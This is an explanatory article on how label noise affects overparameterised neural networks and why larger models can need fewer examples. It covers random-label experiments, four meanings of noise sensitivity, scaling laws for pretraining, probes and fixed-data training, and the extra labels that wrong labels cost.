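# Label noise and the data needs of overparameterised neural networks

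## Label noise, overparameterised networks and what "sensitive" can mean

Label noise means wrong labels in a machine-learning model's training data, such as a photograph of a dog labelled "cat". The noise rate, written η, is the fraction of training labels that are wrong. Most large datasets contain some noise, because annotators make mistakes, instructions don't cover every case, and automatic labelling tools make errors. Large neural networks can fit these wrong labels exactly. They also often need fewer examples than small networks to reach a given accuracy, and it is not obvious whether a network that learns more from each example should be harmed more or less by wrong labels. The question is hard partly because "sensitive" can refer to several quantities, and one can rise while another falls.

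In supervised training, an algorithm takes inputs paired with labels and returns a model that assigns labels to new inputs. A neural network's behaviour depends on its parameters, which are numerical weights. A network can have anywhere from thousands to many billions of them. Training usually starts from random weights and changes them in small steps. Each step lowers the loss, which measures how far the model's outputs are from the labels in a small batch of examples. One pass through the whole dataset is called an epoch.

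Training error is the share of training examples on which the model's answer differs from the given label. Test error is the same share on examples kept out of training. With label noise, a model with zero training error matches the wrong labels too. If the test labels come from the same faulty process, even a perfect classifier will have a test error of about η. Clean test error avoids this by checking the model's answers on unseen examples against the correct labels.

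Regularisation is any measure that discourages a network from fitting its training data closely. Weight decay pulls the weights towards zero, early stopping ends training before the network fits the data completely, and data augmentation adds altered copies of the inputs, such as shifted or cropped images.

### Kinds of label noise

Take a set of handwritten digits with η = 0.2. Under symmetric noise, a fifth of the 4s carry some other digit as their label, and each of the nine wrong digits is equally likely. With K classes, true label y and given label ỹ,

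P(ỹ = j | y = i) = 1 − η if j = i, and η/(K − 1) otherwise.

Class-dependent noise lets these probabilities vary with the true class, so a K-by-K table describes it completely. Pair-flip noise is an extreme case, in which every mislabelled 4 becomes a 5 and every mislabelled 5 becomes a 6. Instance-dependent noise varies with the individual input as well. Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026) give two examples in *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*. One is a 4 whose open top has filled in, so that it looks like a 9. The other is a low-contrast photograph in which a dog's fur and snout fade, leaving only a catlike silhouette. Class-dependent or instance-dependent errors that follow patterns like these count as systematic noise.

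Human labelling errors tend to be instance-dependent. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) compares networks trained on human labels for *CIFAR-10*, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with networks trained on artificial label noise. The networks learned the human errors more easily than the artificial ones, which the paper attributes to people's tendency to mislabel ambiguous images.

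The kind of noise determines how much correct information remains in the labels. Under symmetric noise, the correct label remains the most common one for a given sort of image as long as 1 − η > η/(K − 1), or equivalently η < (K − 1)/K. This threshold is 90% with ten classes and 99.9% with a thousand, and *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (2022) shows that the best possible classifier largely keeps its clean accuracy up to that point. Under pair-flip noise, the threshold is 50%. These thresholds apply to an ideal classifier that knows the exact probabilities. A network that fits every label in a limited sample can go wrong at much lower noise rates.

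Even "all labels are wrong" is ambiguous. Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, trained a plain fully connected network on MNIST handwritten digits after giving every image a label drawn from the nine incorrect classes. Test accuracy fell to 0.5%, far below the 10% expected from guessing. These labels still carry information because they are never the true class, and the network had learned to avoid the right answer. When the labels were drawn at random from all ten classes, accuracy was 10.1%.

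### The random-label experiment

Before about 2016, researchers generally expected a model flexible enough to fit noise to do so and therefore predict badly. In *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) trace this expectation to statistical learning theory, where the capacity of a class of models measures how flexibly its members can fit any set of labels. If capacity is finite and there is enough data, then with high probability every model in the class has a training error close to its error on new examples. The larger the capacity, the more data this guarantee requires. This is the basis for the familiar advice to choose a model complex enough to capture the pattern but not so complex that it also fits chance features of the sample.

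In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced every label in the 50,000-image CIFAR-10 training set with a random one, then trained several standard image networks with the settings they had used for the true labels. Training did not stall, even though the labels no longer had any relation to the images. The table gives their results without weight decay or data augmentation. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a plain fully connected network.

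| Network | Parameters | True labels: training / test accuracy | Random labels: training / test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 100.0% / 85.75% | 100.0% / 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 100.0% / 76.07% | 99.82% / 9.86% |
| MLP, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 100.0% / 52.39% | 100.0% / 10.48% |
| MLP, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 100.0% / 50.51% | 99.34% / 10.61% |

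On ImageNet, with about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network reached 95.20% training accuracy on random labels but only 0.11% test accuracy, roughly chance. Zhang and colleagues also corrupted only part of the CIFAR-10 labels. The networks fitted the training set perfectly at every noise level, while test error rose steadily towards the 90% expected from random guessing. So the networks had learned whatever signal remained and also fitted the noise. *Fisher Rank Inflation* (2026) reports the same pattern for ResNet-18, a common image network, on CIFAR-10 with symmetric noise. Training accuracy is nearly perfect at each tested noise rate, and clean test accuracy falls as the rate rises.

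Zhang and colleagues also prove that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels on any n distinct inputs of d numbers each. They project the inputs onto a line so that no two land on the same point, and set one hidden unit's threshold just before each point. A unit outputs zero for every input that lies before its threshold, so the first unit's output weight can make the first label right, the second unit's weight can make the second right without changing the first, and so on along the line. For CIFAR-10, cropped as in the experiments, the network needs 2 × 50,000 + 2,352 = 102,352 weights, less than a tenth of the number in the smallest network in the table. The proof establishes only that suitable weights exist, so the experiments were needed to show that ordinary training finds them.

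A network is overparameterised for a dataset if it has enough parameters to fit all the training labels, even random ones. Interpolation means fitting every training label exactly, whether the label is right or wrong. In practice, researchers set a cut-off for interpolation; Baygorrea and Gomes use 99.9% accuracy on the given labels.

The two pairs of columns together contradict the classical expectation. As Sterkenburg and colleagues point out, a training procedure confined to simple models could not have fitted random labels, yet the same procedure gives good test accuracy on true ones. The theory therefore can't be defended by supposing that training only ever reaches a small, simple part of what a network could express. Regularisation does not reconcile the theory with these results either. With weight decay and augmentation, the small Inception network's test accuracy on true labels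 rose only from 85.75% to 89.05%, and on ImageNet the larger network still fitted 91.18% of random labels with weight decay and dropout (the random silencing of units during training). One exception was the small AlexNet, which failed to fit random labels once weight decay was on.

There is also a short argument that no refinement of the classical guarantee will cover interpolation of noisy data. Suppose that even the best classifier disagrees with a fraction q of labels drawn from the noisy source. An interpolating model has a training error of 0 and an error of at least q on fresh noisy labels, so the gap between the two is at least q however much data one collects. This limit applies only when the test labels are also noisy, and a model could in principle interpolate wrong labels and still classify new inputs well.

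None of this contradicts the theorems, which give conditions that guarantee good generalisation. Sterkenburg and colleagues stress that the lack of a guarantee does not predict failure. The random-label experiment also did not settle the effect of network size. All the networks in the table could fit the noise, and the two with the most parameters differ by 33 points on true labels. Zhang and colleagues did not compare small and large versions of one design at a fixed noise rate. Later experiments that made this comparison found, among other things, double descent, in which test error peaks near the size at which a network can just fit every label.

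### Four meanings of "more sensitive"

Someone who reports that a larger network is more sensitive to label noise may mean that it fits more of the wrong labels. The natural measure is the fraction of mislabelled training examples on which the model outputs the wrong label it was given. Or the claim may be about clean test error: at the same noise rate, the larger network's is higher than the smaller one's. It may instead compare each network with itself, so that the more sensitive one is whichever loses more accuracy when noisy labels replace clean ones. Sáez, Luengo and Herrera (2015), in *Evaluating the classifier behavior with noisy data considering performance and robustness*, discuss a standard formula for this, the relative loss of accuracy,

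(A₀ − A_η) / A₀,

where A₀ is the accuracy after training on clean labels and A_η the accuracy at noise rate η. Finally, the claim may be that the larger network reproduces systematic errors on new inputs, for instance by calling unseen low-contrast dogs cats because the training labels did.

In an invented example of how the first three can conflict, two networks train on 10,000 images, 2,000 of which have wrong labels from symmetric noise.

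| | Small network | Large network |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels fitted | 600 of 2,000 (30%) | 2,000 of 2,000 (100%) |
| Clean test error after training on clean labels | 15% | 5% |
| Clean test error after training on noisy labels | 20% | 14% |
| Relative loss of accuracy | 5/85 = 5.9% | 9/95 = 9.5% |

The large network fits more than three times as many wrong labels and loses more accuracy, both in points and in proportion. It is still six points more accurate than the small network when both are trained on the noisy data, so it is the better choice for a user who has to work with these labels. Cleaning the labels gains nine points with the large network and five with the small one, which matters to a user deciding whether to pay for relabelling. The example can't measure how far either network reproduces systematic errors, because symmetric noise contains no pattern to reproduce.

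Sáez and colleagues have good reason to distrust relative loss as a measure on its own. A classifier that guesses at random between two equally common classes scores 50% at every noise rate, so its relative loss is zero and it counts as perfectly robust. Their alternative, the equalised loss of accuracy, divides the error at noise rate η by the clean-data accuracy, which penalises a poor starting point. On the invented figures, it is 20/85 = 0.24 for the small network and 14/95 = 0.15 for the large one, which reverses the ranking by relative loss. For the question of size, clean-data accuracy and the loss caused by noise are better kept separate, because larger networks usually start with higher clean-data accuracy and so have more accuracy to lose.

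Measures of sensitivity can also disagree in real experiments. In *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026), two language models learned to classify reviews as positive or negative with 20% of the training labels flipped. Their clean test errors were almost identical, with GPT-2 (124 million parameters) reaching 90.72% accuracy and Qwen2 (500 million) reaching 90.71%. But with clean training labels GPT-2 had scored 91.33% and Qwen2 94.41%, so the noise lowered GPT-2's accuracy by 0.6 points and Qwen2's by 3.7. The models also differ in their original training and fine-tuning method, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of size.

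A model can fit wrong labels and lose almost no accuracy on clean data. The language models in *Reason to Rote* (2025) were trained on addition problems, some with false answers, such as 3012 + 2473 = 7143. By the end of training, they gave the false answers on those examples and nearly always gave the right answers on new sums. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) describes models trained on arithmetic tasks with noisy labels that reach 100% training accuracy early and improve on test examples only much later. The larger models reach high training accuracy sooner, so counting fitted labels partway through training would rank them as more sensitive, whatever their eventual test error.

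The choice of when to stop training matters as much as the choice of what to measure. In Baygorrea and Gomes' runs with 20% of MNIST labels wrong, the network gave the correct answer on 96.3% of the mislabelled training images after five epochs, and clean test accuracy peaked at about that time, at 97.3%. After 200 epochs, the network had fitted 98% of the wrong labels and clean accuracy had fallen to 85.5%. A network trained equally long on clean labels reached 98.5%, so the noisy network was 1.2 points worse at its best epoch and 13 points worse at the end. A comparison of network sizes can therefore give different results depending on whether each network is stopped at its best epoch or trained to the end.

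When noise is systematic, the count of fitted labels can also mislead, because a network can match wrong labels without memorising them. Under 40% pair-flip noise, the same kind of network matched 21% of the wrong labels after one epoch, compared with the roughly 19% expected if its answers were unrelated to which images were mislabelled. It had begun to classify some 4s as 5s, whether or not they were mislabelled. This is a learned rule, which will carry over to new images. Memorisation means fitting an example's label only because that example was in the training set, and it need not affect any other input. Telling the two apart requires new inputs of the affected kind with correct labels. An ordinary test set may hide the problem, because if its labels follow the same faulty pattern, the errors the model reproduces are counted as correct.

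Few studies report all four quantities. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026), for instance, measures how wrong labels affect a fine-tuned classifier's accuracy but not how well the classifier fitted its training set. The paper acknowledges that its results do not show whether the classifier memorised the wrong labels.

### Which networks interpolate their data

Whether a network counts as overparameterised depends on its size, its training data and the training procedure. Classifiers trained on small datasets are clear examples of overparameterised networks. The CIFAR-10 networks above had 24 to 35 parameters per training image and were trained on each image many times.

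Language models are first pretrained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a huge corpus, so every token serves as a label for the text before it. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) describes most pretraining as roughly a single epoch. Whether these models have more parameters than data depends on whether the data is counted in tokens or documents. In *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) say that training uses computing power most efficiently at about 20 tokens per parameter, yet modern language models have hundreds of times more parameters than training documents. Many models are trained on well over 20 tokens per parameter. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) reports that the OLMo-2 model with about 1 billion parameters was trained on 4 trillion tokens, or some 4,000 per parameter.

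A rough calculation suggests that such a model could not interpolate its training data. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, estimate that GPT-type models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is 0.18 bits per token. Finzi and colleagues put a typical training loss at around 2 nats, or 2.9 bits, per token. This is roughly the information the model would still have to store to predict every token with certainty, and it is about sixteen times the available capacity. Both inputs are approximate, but the shortfall is large enough for the conclusion to hold despite considerable error in them. The conclusion also fits the very small difference between training and test loss that Finzi and colleagues report for models trained for few epochs. A model can still memorise particular passages, especially ones that recur.

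Training for a single epoch is becoming less common because demand for public text is growing faster than the supply. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, found that a token's second appearance helps nearly as much as fresh text, and that the harm from further repeats grows with the number of parameters per unique token. With the corpus fixed, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. They measured loss on unseen text, not how models fit wrong labels, but this much repetition brings pretraining closer to the conditions of the image experiments.

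Fine-tuning, the further training of a pretrained model on a smaller dataset for a particular task, is often in the overparameterised regime, since a model with billions of parameters may be trained on a few thousand labelled examples several times over. However, experiments by Tänzer and colleagues (2022), reviewed in *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning*, found that the language model BERT goes through a fitting phase and a settling phase before it starts to memorise noisy labels, so a short run may end before interpolation. The total parameter count can also mislead, because many people fine-tune with adapters, small sets of added weights that are trained while the rest of the model stays frozen. The same review cites work by Kim and colleagues (2024) in which adapters and similar methods generally withstood noise rates of 20% to 60% better than full fine-tuning did, which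 they attribute to the adapters' limited capacity to memorise.

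## Why a larger model can need fewer examples

Larger networks often get by with fewer examples, even though the classical guarantees require more data as capacity grows. A model's sample efficiency is how few training examples it needs to reach a given error. If a small model first reaches the error ε after n_small(ε) examples and a large one after n_large(ε), the large model's data saving is

n_small(ε) / n_large(ε).

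How many fewer examples the larger model needs depends on the target error ε. As ε falls towards the lowest error the small model can reach, the number of examples the small model needs, n_small, grows without limit. Below that point the ratio is undefined, because the small model can't reach the target with any number of examples.

"A larger model needs less data" can mean three things. A larger model may learn more from each fresh training example. A larger pretrained model may need fewer labels to adapt to a new task. Adding parameters alone may help when the dataset is fixed. Evidence for one claim doesn't necessarily support the others, because they differ in what grows and in what counts as an example.

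### Learning more from each token

The best-known evidence that larger models learn more per example comes from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained language models with up to 1.5 billion parameters on as many as 23 billion tokens of web text, and measured the loss on unseen text in nats per token. Larger models reached any given loss after fewer training steps and fewer tokens. For runs with effectively unlimited data, they fitted the curve

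L(N, S) = (N_c / N)^0.077 + (S_c / S)^0.76.

Here N is the number of parameters (excluding the embeddings, which turn tokens into vectors), S is the number of training steps with very large batches, N_c is 6.5 × 10¹³ and S_c is 2,100. The first term is the loss the model would reach if training never stopped. The second is the loss that training has yet to remove, and it does not depend on N. On this fit, a larger model reaches a given loss in fewer steps because its final loss is lower, not because it removes the remaining loss faster.

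Suppose the target loss is 3.0. A model with 100 million parameters has a final loss of about 2.80, so training must reduce the second term to 0.20, which takes about 17,800 steps. A model with a billion parameters has a final loss of about 2.35, so training can stop when the second term reaches 0.65, after about 3,700 steps. Kaplan and colleagues found that the most efficient batch size depends on the loss and not on the size of the model, so the ratio of steps is also the ratio of tokens, and the larger model needs about a fifth of the data. But each token takes ten times as much computation, so the larger model's run takes about twice as much overall.

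The same paper also finds that a larger model needs more tokens to reach its own best performance, even though it needs fewer to match a smaller model. The penalty for having too little data, measured against what the same model could achieve on unlimited data, depends on N^0.74/D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the dataset. A model eight times larger therefore needs about five times as much data to avoid a larger penalty. Sample efficiency instead compares how many tokens two models need to reach the same fixed target.

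### Why larger models still get more data

In practice, developers train larger models on more text, because they have a budget to spend well. Training a language model takes about C = 6ND arithmetic operations, so a fixed budget C forces a choice between a larger model and more tokens. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, studied this choice with over 400 models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters. One of their three methods was to fit the formula

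L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28.

The constant 1.69 estimates how unpredictable text is even for a perfect model. The second term is the cost of having a finite model, and the third is the cost of training it on finite data. Substituting D = C/(6N) and setting the derivative with respect to N to zero gives the best split:

0.34 × 406.4 / N^0.34 = 0.28 × 410.7 / D^0.28.

In words, a 1% increase in parameters and a 1% increase in tokens should lower the loss by the same amount. If a developer spends all of a budget increase on parameters, the left side shrinks while the right side stays the same, so additional compute would lower the loss more if spent on data. Model and dataset therefore have to grow together. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) points out that the best number of tokens per parameter would change with the budget only to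 the extent that the two exponents differ. They are close enough for the ratio to stay near 20. Hoffmann and colleagues' estimates range from 20 billion tokens for a model with 1 billion parameters to 21 trillion for one with a trillion.

For ten times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues had recommended a model 5.5 times larger and only 1.8 times as much data, whereas equal scaling makes both about 3.2 times larger. Hoffmann and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the learning rate, which sets the size of the steps in training. Kaplan and colleagues used the same learning-rate schedule for every run and took losses from partway through to estimate how shorter runs would perform. A run planned to end at that point would have lowered its learning rate by then and reached a lower loss, so their estimates made short runs look worse than they were. Most of their models were also much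 smaller than those Hoffmann and colleagues trained.

Hoffmann and colleagues tested their advice by training Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, on the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, and Gopher scored 60.0%. This doesn't show that the larger model was less sample-efficient, since Gopher saw less than a quarter as much text. By the fitted formula, a model of Gopher's size would match Chinchilla's loss after about 750 billion tokens, roughly half of what Chinchilla used, but would need about twice the compute. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) accordingly lists sample efficiency separately from the advice on how to divide a compute budget.

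The best ratio of tokens to parameters can also differ from 20. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, cites later work in which the best ratio was lower for higher-quality data.

### Fewer labels for a new task

Needing fewer examples helps most when training a model on a new task, which, unlike pretraining, usually requires labels from people or other models. The most detailed measurements come from *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026). A probe is a small classifier that takes as input a language model's activations, the numbers its layers compute while processing a text, and leaves the model unchanged. Developers use probes to watch for harmful requests because they take very little compute to run. Wu and Wei trained probes on 20 base models (pretrained models without further fine-tuning) from five families, with 32 to a million labels for each model.

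They derive their laws from a task in which the probe has to tell true statements from false ones, such as "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army" from the same sentence with the Marine Corps. Their measure of error is the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen true statement and a randomly chosen false one in the wrong order, so guessing scores 0.5. As labels accumulate, the error falls from 0.5 towards a floor that depends on the model. Across seven sizes of the model Qwen2.5, the smallest, with 0.5 billion parameters, needed 8,200 labels to cover half that distance. The largest, with 72 billion, needed 240. One formula describes all seven models:

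E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) · B / (B + D√N), with E(N) = 0.15 · N^(−0.22),

where N is in billions of parameters, D is the number of labels and B is 3,400. The last fraction is the share of the distance still to cover. It equals 1 with no labels and one half when D = B/√N, so a model four times larger gets halfway with half the labels. The floor E(N) also drops by about 14% with each doubling of N. This is a stronger effect than in Kaplan and colleagues' curve, where size lowers only the final loss. Here it lowers the floor and also speeds up the approach to it.

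Suppose a team wants an error of 0.15 and can choose between a 7-billion and a 72-billion-parameter model.

| | N = 7 | N = 72 |
|---|---|---|
| Floor E(N) | 0.098 | 0.059 |
| Share of the distance that may remain | 0.130 | 0.207 |
| Required D√N | 22,800 | 13,000 |
| Labels D | about 8,600 | about 1,500 |

The larger model needs between a fifth and a sixth of the labels. The √N accounts for a factor of 3.2 in this reduction, and the lower floor accounts for the remaining factor of about 1.75. At a billion parameters the floor is itself 0.15, so a model of that size or smaller would not reach the target with any number of labels. The larger model does need more computation, because passing 1,500 examples through it takes nearly twice as much as passing 8,600 through the smaller one.

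These counts are rough. The formula misses the measured errors by 0.03 on average, and shifting the target by that much either way gives a range of 5,000 to 22,000 labels for the smaller model and about 1,100 to 2,500 for the larger one, so the larger model still needs fewer. If anything, the formula understates the difference between the smallest and largest models. It gives half-distance counts of 4,800 and 400, a twelvefold difference, while the separate fits gave a 34-fold difference. The labels for this task also come from a table of facts and contain very few errors, so the counts don't include the extra examples that label noise would require.

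Wu and Wei found the same pattern in the other four families and on five other tasks, including spotting jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's restrictions), though each combination needed its own constants. When fitted to the smaller models in a family, the laws predicted the error of the next larger one to within 0.02 in 72% of cases. The floor formula fitted worst on a content-moderation task whose labels mix human votes with judgements by language models. Wu and Wei suspect those labels are noisier.

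Enlarging the monitored model reduced the number of labels needed, but training changed only the probe that reads it. On the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, the probe has 100,352 weights because it reads every layer. Wu and Wei also tried a simpler probe that reads one layer at the last token and has 3,584 weights. The comparison between the two probes fits the old expectation that training more weights takes more labels. On the 32-billion-parameter model, the simpler probe did better with fewer than about 9,100 labels and the bigger one did better with more. The probes differ in design as well as size, however, so capacity may not be the whole reason.

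The likely explanation is that a larger pretrained model has already learned most of what the task requires. If its activations separate true statements from false ones fairly cleanly, the probe needs labels only to locate that separation. In that case, better pretraining reduces the number of labels needed, and parameter count is partly a proxy for pretraining quality. Two of Wu and Wei's results support this explanation. Probe error kept falling as pretraining went on, even though model size stayed fixed. And B ranged from 3,400 for Qwen2.5 down to 400 for the newer Qwen3.5. By the formula, that difference between families reduces the half-distance count as much as making the model 72 times larger would. The laws are useful for predicting how many labels a given model will need, but they can't show that adding parameters reduces that number when everything else is equal.

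### More parameters when the data are fixed

The remaining claim is about networks trained without fresh data or earlier training, where only the number of parameters changes. This setting is the closest to the classical worry about capacity.

In early experiments, Kaplan and colleagues found that increasing model size on a small, fixed dataset eventually stopped helping and the larger models began to overfit, even though training stopped once the test loss no longer improved. They used the same light regularisation throughout (10% dropout) and warned that better regularisation might change the result.

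Čadež and Kim (2025), in *Neural Scaling Laws for Deep Regression*, found something similar outside language. Their networks estimated three physical properties of a magnetic crystal from simulated images, so the target values were known exactly. For one of these properties, with only 224 or 448 training images, the error levelled off as fully connected networks grew and in places rose slightly. Size helped much more when there were more images. Doubling the number of parameters cut the error by about 14% at the low end of the range of dataset sizes and by about half towards the high end. Larger networks also gained more from extra data. Doubling the dataset divided the error by roughly 1.7 in the smallest networks and by about 3.5 in large ones. All of these networks started from random weights, so the benefit of size can't have come from pretraining, though it did depend on having enough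 examples.

In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) make the strongest case for adding parameters when the data is fixed. Because web text grows by only about 3% a year, they asked how to get the best model from a fixed 200 million tokens with unlimited compute. They began with the usual recipe, including a weight decay of 0.1, and chose the best learning rate and number of epochs for each model size. With this recipe, making the model ten times larger improved the loss by less than 0.1, and the model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than the one with 600 million. Repeating the data did not solve the problem, because after enough epochs the loss on unseen text went back up.

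Then they tuned weight decay as well. The best value was 0.8 for a model with 150 million parameters and 3.2, about 30 times the usual setting, for the two largest. With these values the loss fell steadily with size, following

L(N) = 3.43 + 0.05 / N^1.02,

with N in billions of parameters. The largest model had seven parameters for every training token, 140 times the ratio that Hoffmann and colleagues' rule would give. So more parameters can help when data are fixed, on condition that something stops the network from using them to fit the training set too closely. The formula also shows how quickly the benefit runs out. It gives a loss of about 3.6 at 300 million parameters and just under 3.5 at 1.4 billion, and no single model, however large, would get below 3.43.

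To improve further, Kim and colleagues used ensembles, which are groups of models that start from different random weights, are trained on the data in different orders and have their predictions averaged. Three models of 300 million parameters each, 900 million in total, already beat the limit for a single model of any size. To explain this, the researchers point to a theory by Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) that a single network tends to learn one of several useful features in the data, while separately trained networks happen to learn different ones.

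A data saving of 2 in the table means the usual recipe, at its best model size, would need 400 million tokens to match the result.

| Recipe, 200 million tokens | Loss in the limit | Data saving in the limit | Data saving of the best model trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual weight decay, best size | 3.75 | 1 | 1 |
| Strong weight decay, ever larger model | 3.43 | 2.29 | 2.09 |
| Strong weight decay, ever larger models in ever larger ensembles | 3.17 | 5.17 | 3.75 |

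Kim and colleagues estimated the figure of 5.17 for infinitely many infinitely large models by extrapolating twice and then reading the result off a curve fitted to four dataset sizes. The figure of 3.75, for an ensemble of five 1.4-billion-parameter models, is safer to quote because it comes from runs they carried out, although it still relies on the curve for the usual recipe. Neither figure isolates the effect of size, because the comparison also changes weight decay and the number of models.

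A further experiment suggests that the finished model may not need to be large. Kim and colleagues had an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models generate text, then trained a single new model of 300 million parameters on a mixture of that text and the original tokens. Its loss was 3.36, compared with 3.57 for the best ordinarily trained model of that size and 3.43 for the limit that single models approach as they grow. When a single 300-million-parameter model generated the text instead, the new model still roughly matched that limit. The extra parameters and compute helped extract more from the data during training, but a much smaller network could hold most of what the ensemble had learned.

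The follow-up *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) confirms that regularisation has a large effect. With 100 million unique tokens, a model with 257 million parameters reached a loss of 3.88 with the usual weight decay and 3.42 with strong weight decay. That improvement is larger than Kim and colleagues' formula predicts from increasing a 300-million-parameter model to any size, though the two studies used different amounts of data and their losses are not directly comparable.

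Xu and colleagues then trained five sizes of model, from 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on each of four amounts of text, from 100 to 400 million tokens, and retuned the regularisation every time. The grid exposes a flaw in Hoffmann and colleagues' formula for this setting. The formula adds a term for model size to a term for data, so it implies that moving from 400 to 100 million tokens should cost every model the same amount of loss. In fact the cost grew with the size of the model. Xu and colleagues propose a replacement in which the two quantities interact,

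L(N, U) = E + (A / N^ρ + B / U^(ρ/(1+α)))^(α/ρ),

where U is the number of unique tokens, E is the loss that no amount of size or data would remove, and the other letters are fitted constants. Whichever of the two inner terms is larger dominates the sum, so a small model gains little from more text and a large one gains a lot, with ρ setting how sharp the changeover is. When they fitted both formulas without the 400-million-token runs and then predicted those runs, the typical error was 0.006 for the new formula and 0.031 for the old one.

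The interaction occurs because the larger model learns more from each additional token, so it also loses more when tokens are missing. It is still the better model at every amount of text in the grid if its weight decay is set correctly.

Larger models also benefited more from further regularisation. Xu and colleagues added a second training objective, predicting the next token with random parts of the preceding text hidden. When combined with strong weight decay, this lowered the loss by about 0.006 for the smallest model and 0.03 for the two largest, a gain they estimate is equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much unique text. They explain this with a simplified mathematical model in which every passage contains some features that carry over to new text and some incidental details that identify only that passage. A network with spare capacity can lower its training loss by relying on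 the incidental details. Hiding parts of the input makes those details less dependable, which helps more when the network has more spare capacity.

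## How many extra examples wrong labels cost

A data requirement calculated for correct labels, like the probe counts above, is too low if some labels are wrong. For two classes with symmetric noise, a classical result is that D labels with noise rate η are about as useful as D(1 − 2η)² correct ones. Researchers call this number the effective sample size.

### The two-class rule

Write the correct label y as +1 or −1, and suppose a learner averages over many examples to find how strongly some feature of the input goes with the label. The noisy label ỹ equals y with probability 1 − η and −y with probability η, so on average

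E[ỹ | y] = (1 − η)y − ηy = (1 − 2η)y.

The noise multiplies the signal by 1 − 2η. If η is known, dividing the labels by 1 − 2η corrects this but also increases their variance. When the two classes are equally common, a clean label has variance 1 and a corrected noisy label has variance 1/(1 − 2η)². Averaging D corrected labels is therefore as precise as averaging D(1 − 2η)² clean labels.

| Noise rate η | Clean labels that one noisy label is worth | Data needed, relative to clean labels |
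|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.64 | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 0.36 | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 0.16 | 6.3 times |
| 40% | 0.04 | 25 times |
| 45% | 0.01 | 100 times |

Wrong labels increase the number of examples needed by much more than their share of the data suggests. If 20% of the labels were wrong and we knew which ones, we could delete them, keep the other 80%, and make up for the loss by starting with 1.25 times as many examples. The rest of the increase comes from not knowing which labels are wrong. Each wrong label cancels a correct one without reducing the random scatter.

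The rule goes back to Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*. Their learner chooses among N candidate rules, one of which is correct, as when a customs official looks for a rule that identifies smugglers. With clean data, it can take any rule that agrees with every example. With noisy data there may be no such rule, so it takes the one with the fewest disagreements. A rule with true error d disagrees with a noisy label either because the rule is wrong and the label right, or the other way round, which happens at the rate

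d(1 − η) + (1 − d)η = η + d(1 − 2η).

The correct rule disagrees with a fraction η of the labels, and any rule with an error above ε disagrees with at least ε(1 − 2η) more. The number of examples needed to tell two rates apart grows with the inverse square of the gap between them. It is enough to have

m = 2 ln(2N/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2η)²),

where δ is the acceptable probability of failure. With 1,000 candidate rules, ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.02, the formula gives about 900 examples at 10% noise, 1,600 at 20% and 14,400 at 40%.

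Modern classifiers learn by minimising a loss, and Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, in *Learning with Noisy Labels* (2013), extended the analysis to that case. For symmetric flips, they replace the ordinary loss with

[(1 − η) × loss on the given label − η × loss on the other label] / (1 − 2η).

Averaged over the random flips, the corrected loss equals the loss on the correct label. Suppose η is 0.2 and a model's loss on some example is 0.1 for the correct label and 2.5 for the wrong one. The corrected loss is −0.7 if the given label is correct and 3.3 if it is wrong. These average to 0.8 × (−0.7) + 0.2 × 3.3 = 0.1, but the individual values are far more scattered. In the error bound that Natarajan and colleagues prove, 1/(1 − 2η) multiplies a term that, for simple models such as linear classifiers, shrinks with the square root of the number of examples. Keeping the product as small as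 it would be without label noise takes 1/(1 − 2η)² times as much data.

Van Rooyen and Williamson (2015) show in *Learning in the Presence of Corruption* that the same method works for any label noise that a linear transformation can undo. In their upper bounds, such noise raises the error by a constant factor without changing the rate at which it falls as data accumulate. They also derive a rule for spending a labelling budget, which for symmetric flips amounts to buying the labels with the lowest price divided by (1 − 2η)². If correct labels cost 10 cents each, labels at 3 cents with 20% errors are a better buy, equivalent to paying 8.3 cents per correct label. With 30% errors they would be worse, at almost 19 cents.

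*From Theory to Decision Rule* (2026) instead measures the value of a noisy label by how much information it carries about the correct label. For two equally common classes, the value is 0.28 at 20% noise and 0.03 at 40%, slightly below the values in the table. On this account, adding more noisy labels never hurts in the long run if the errors are independent of one another.

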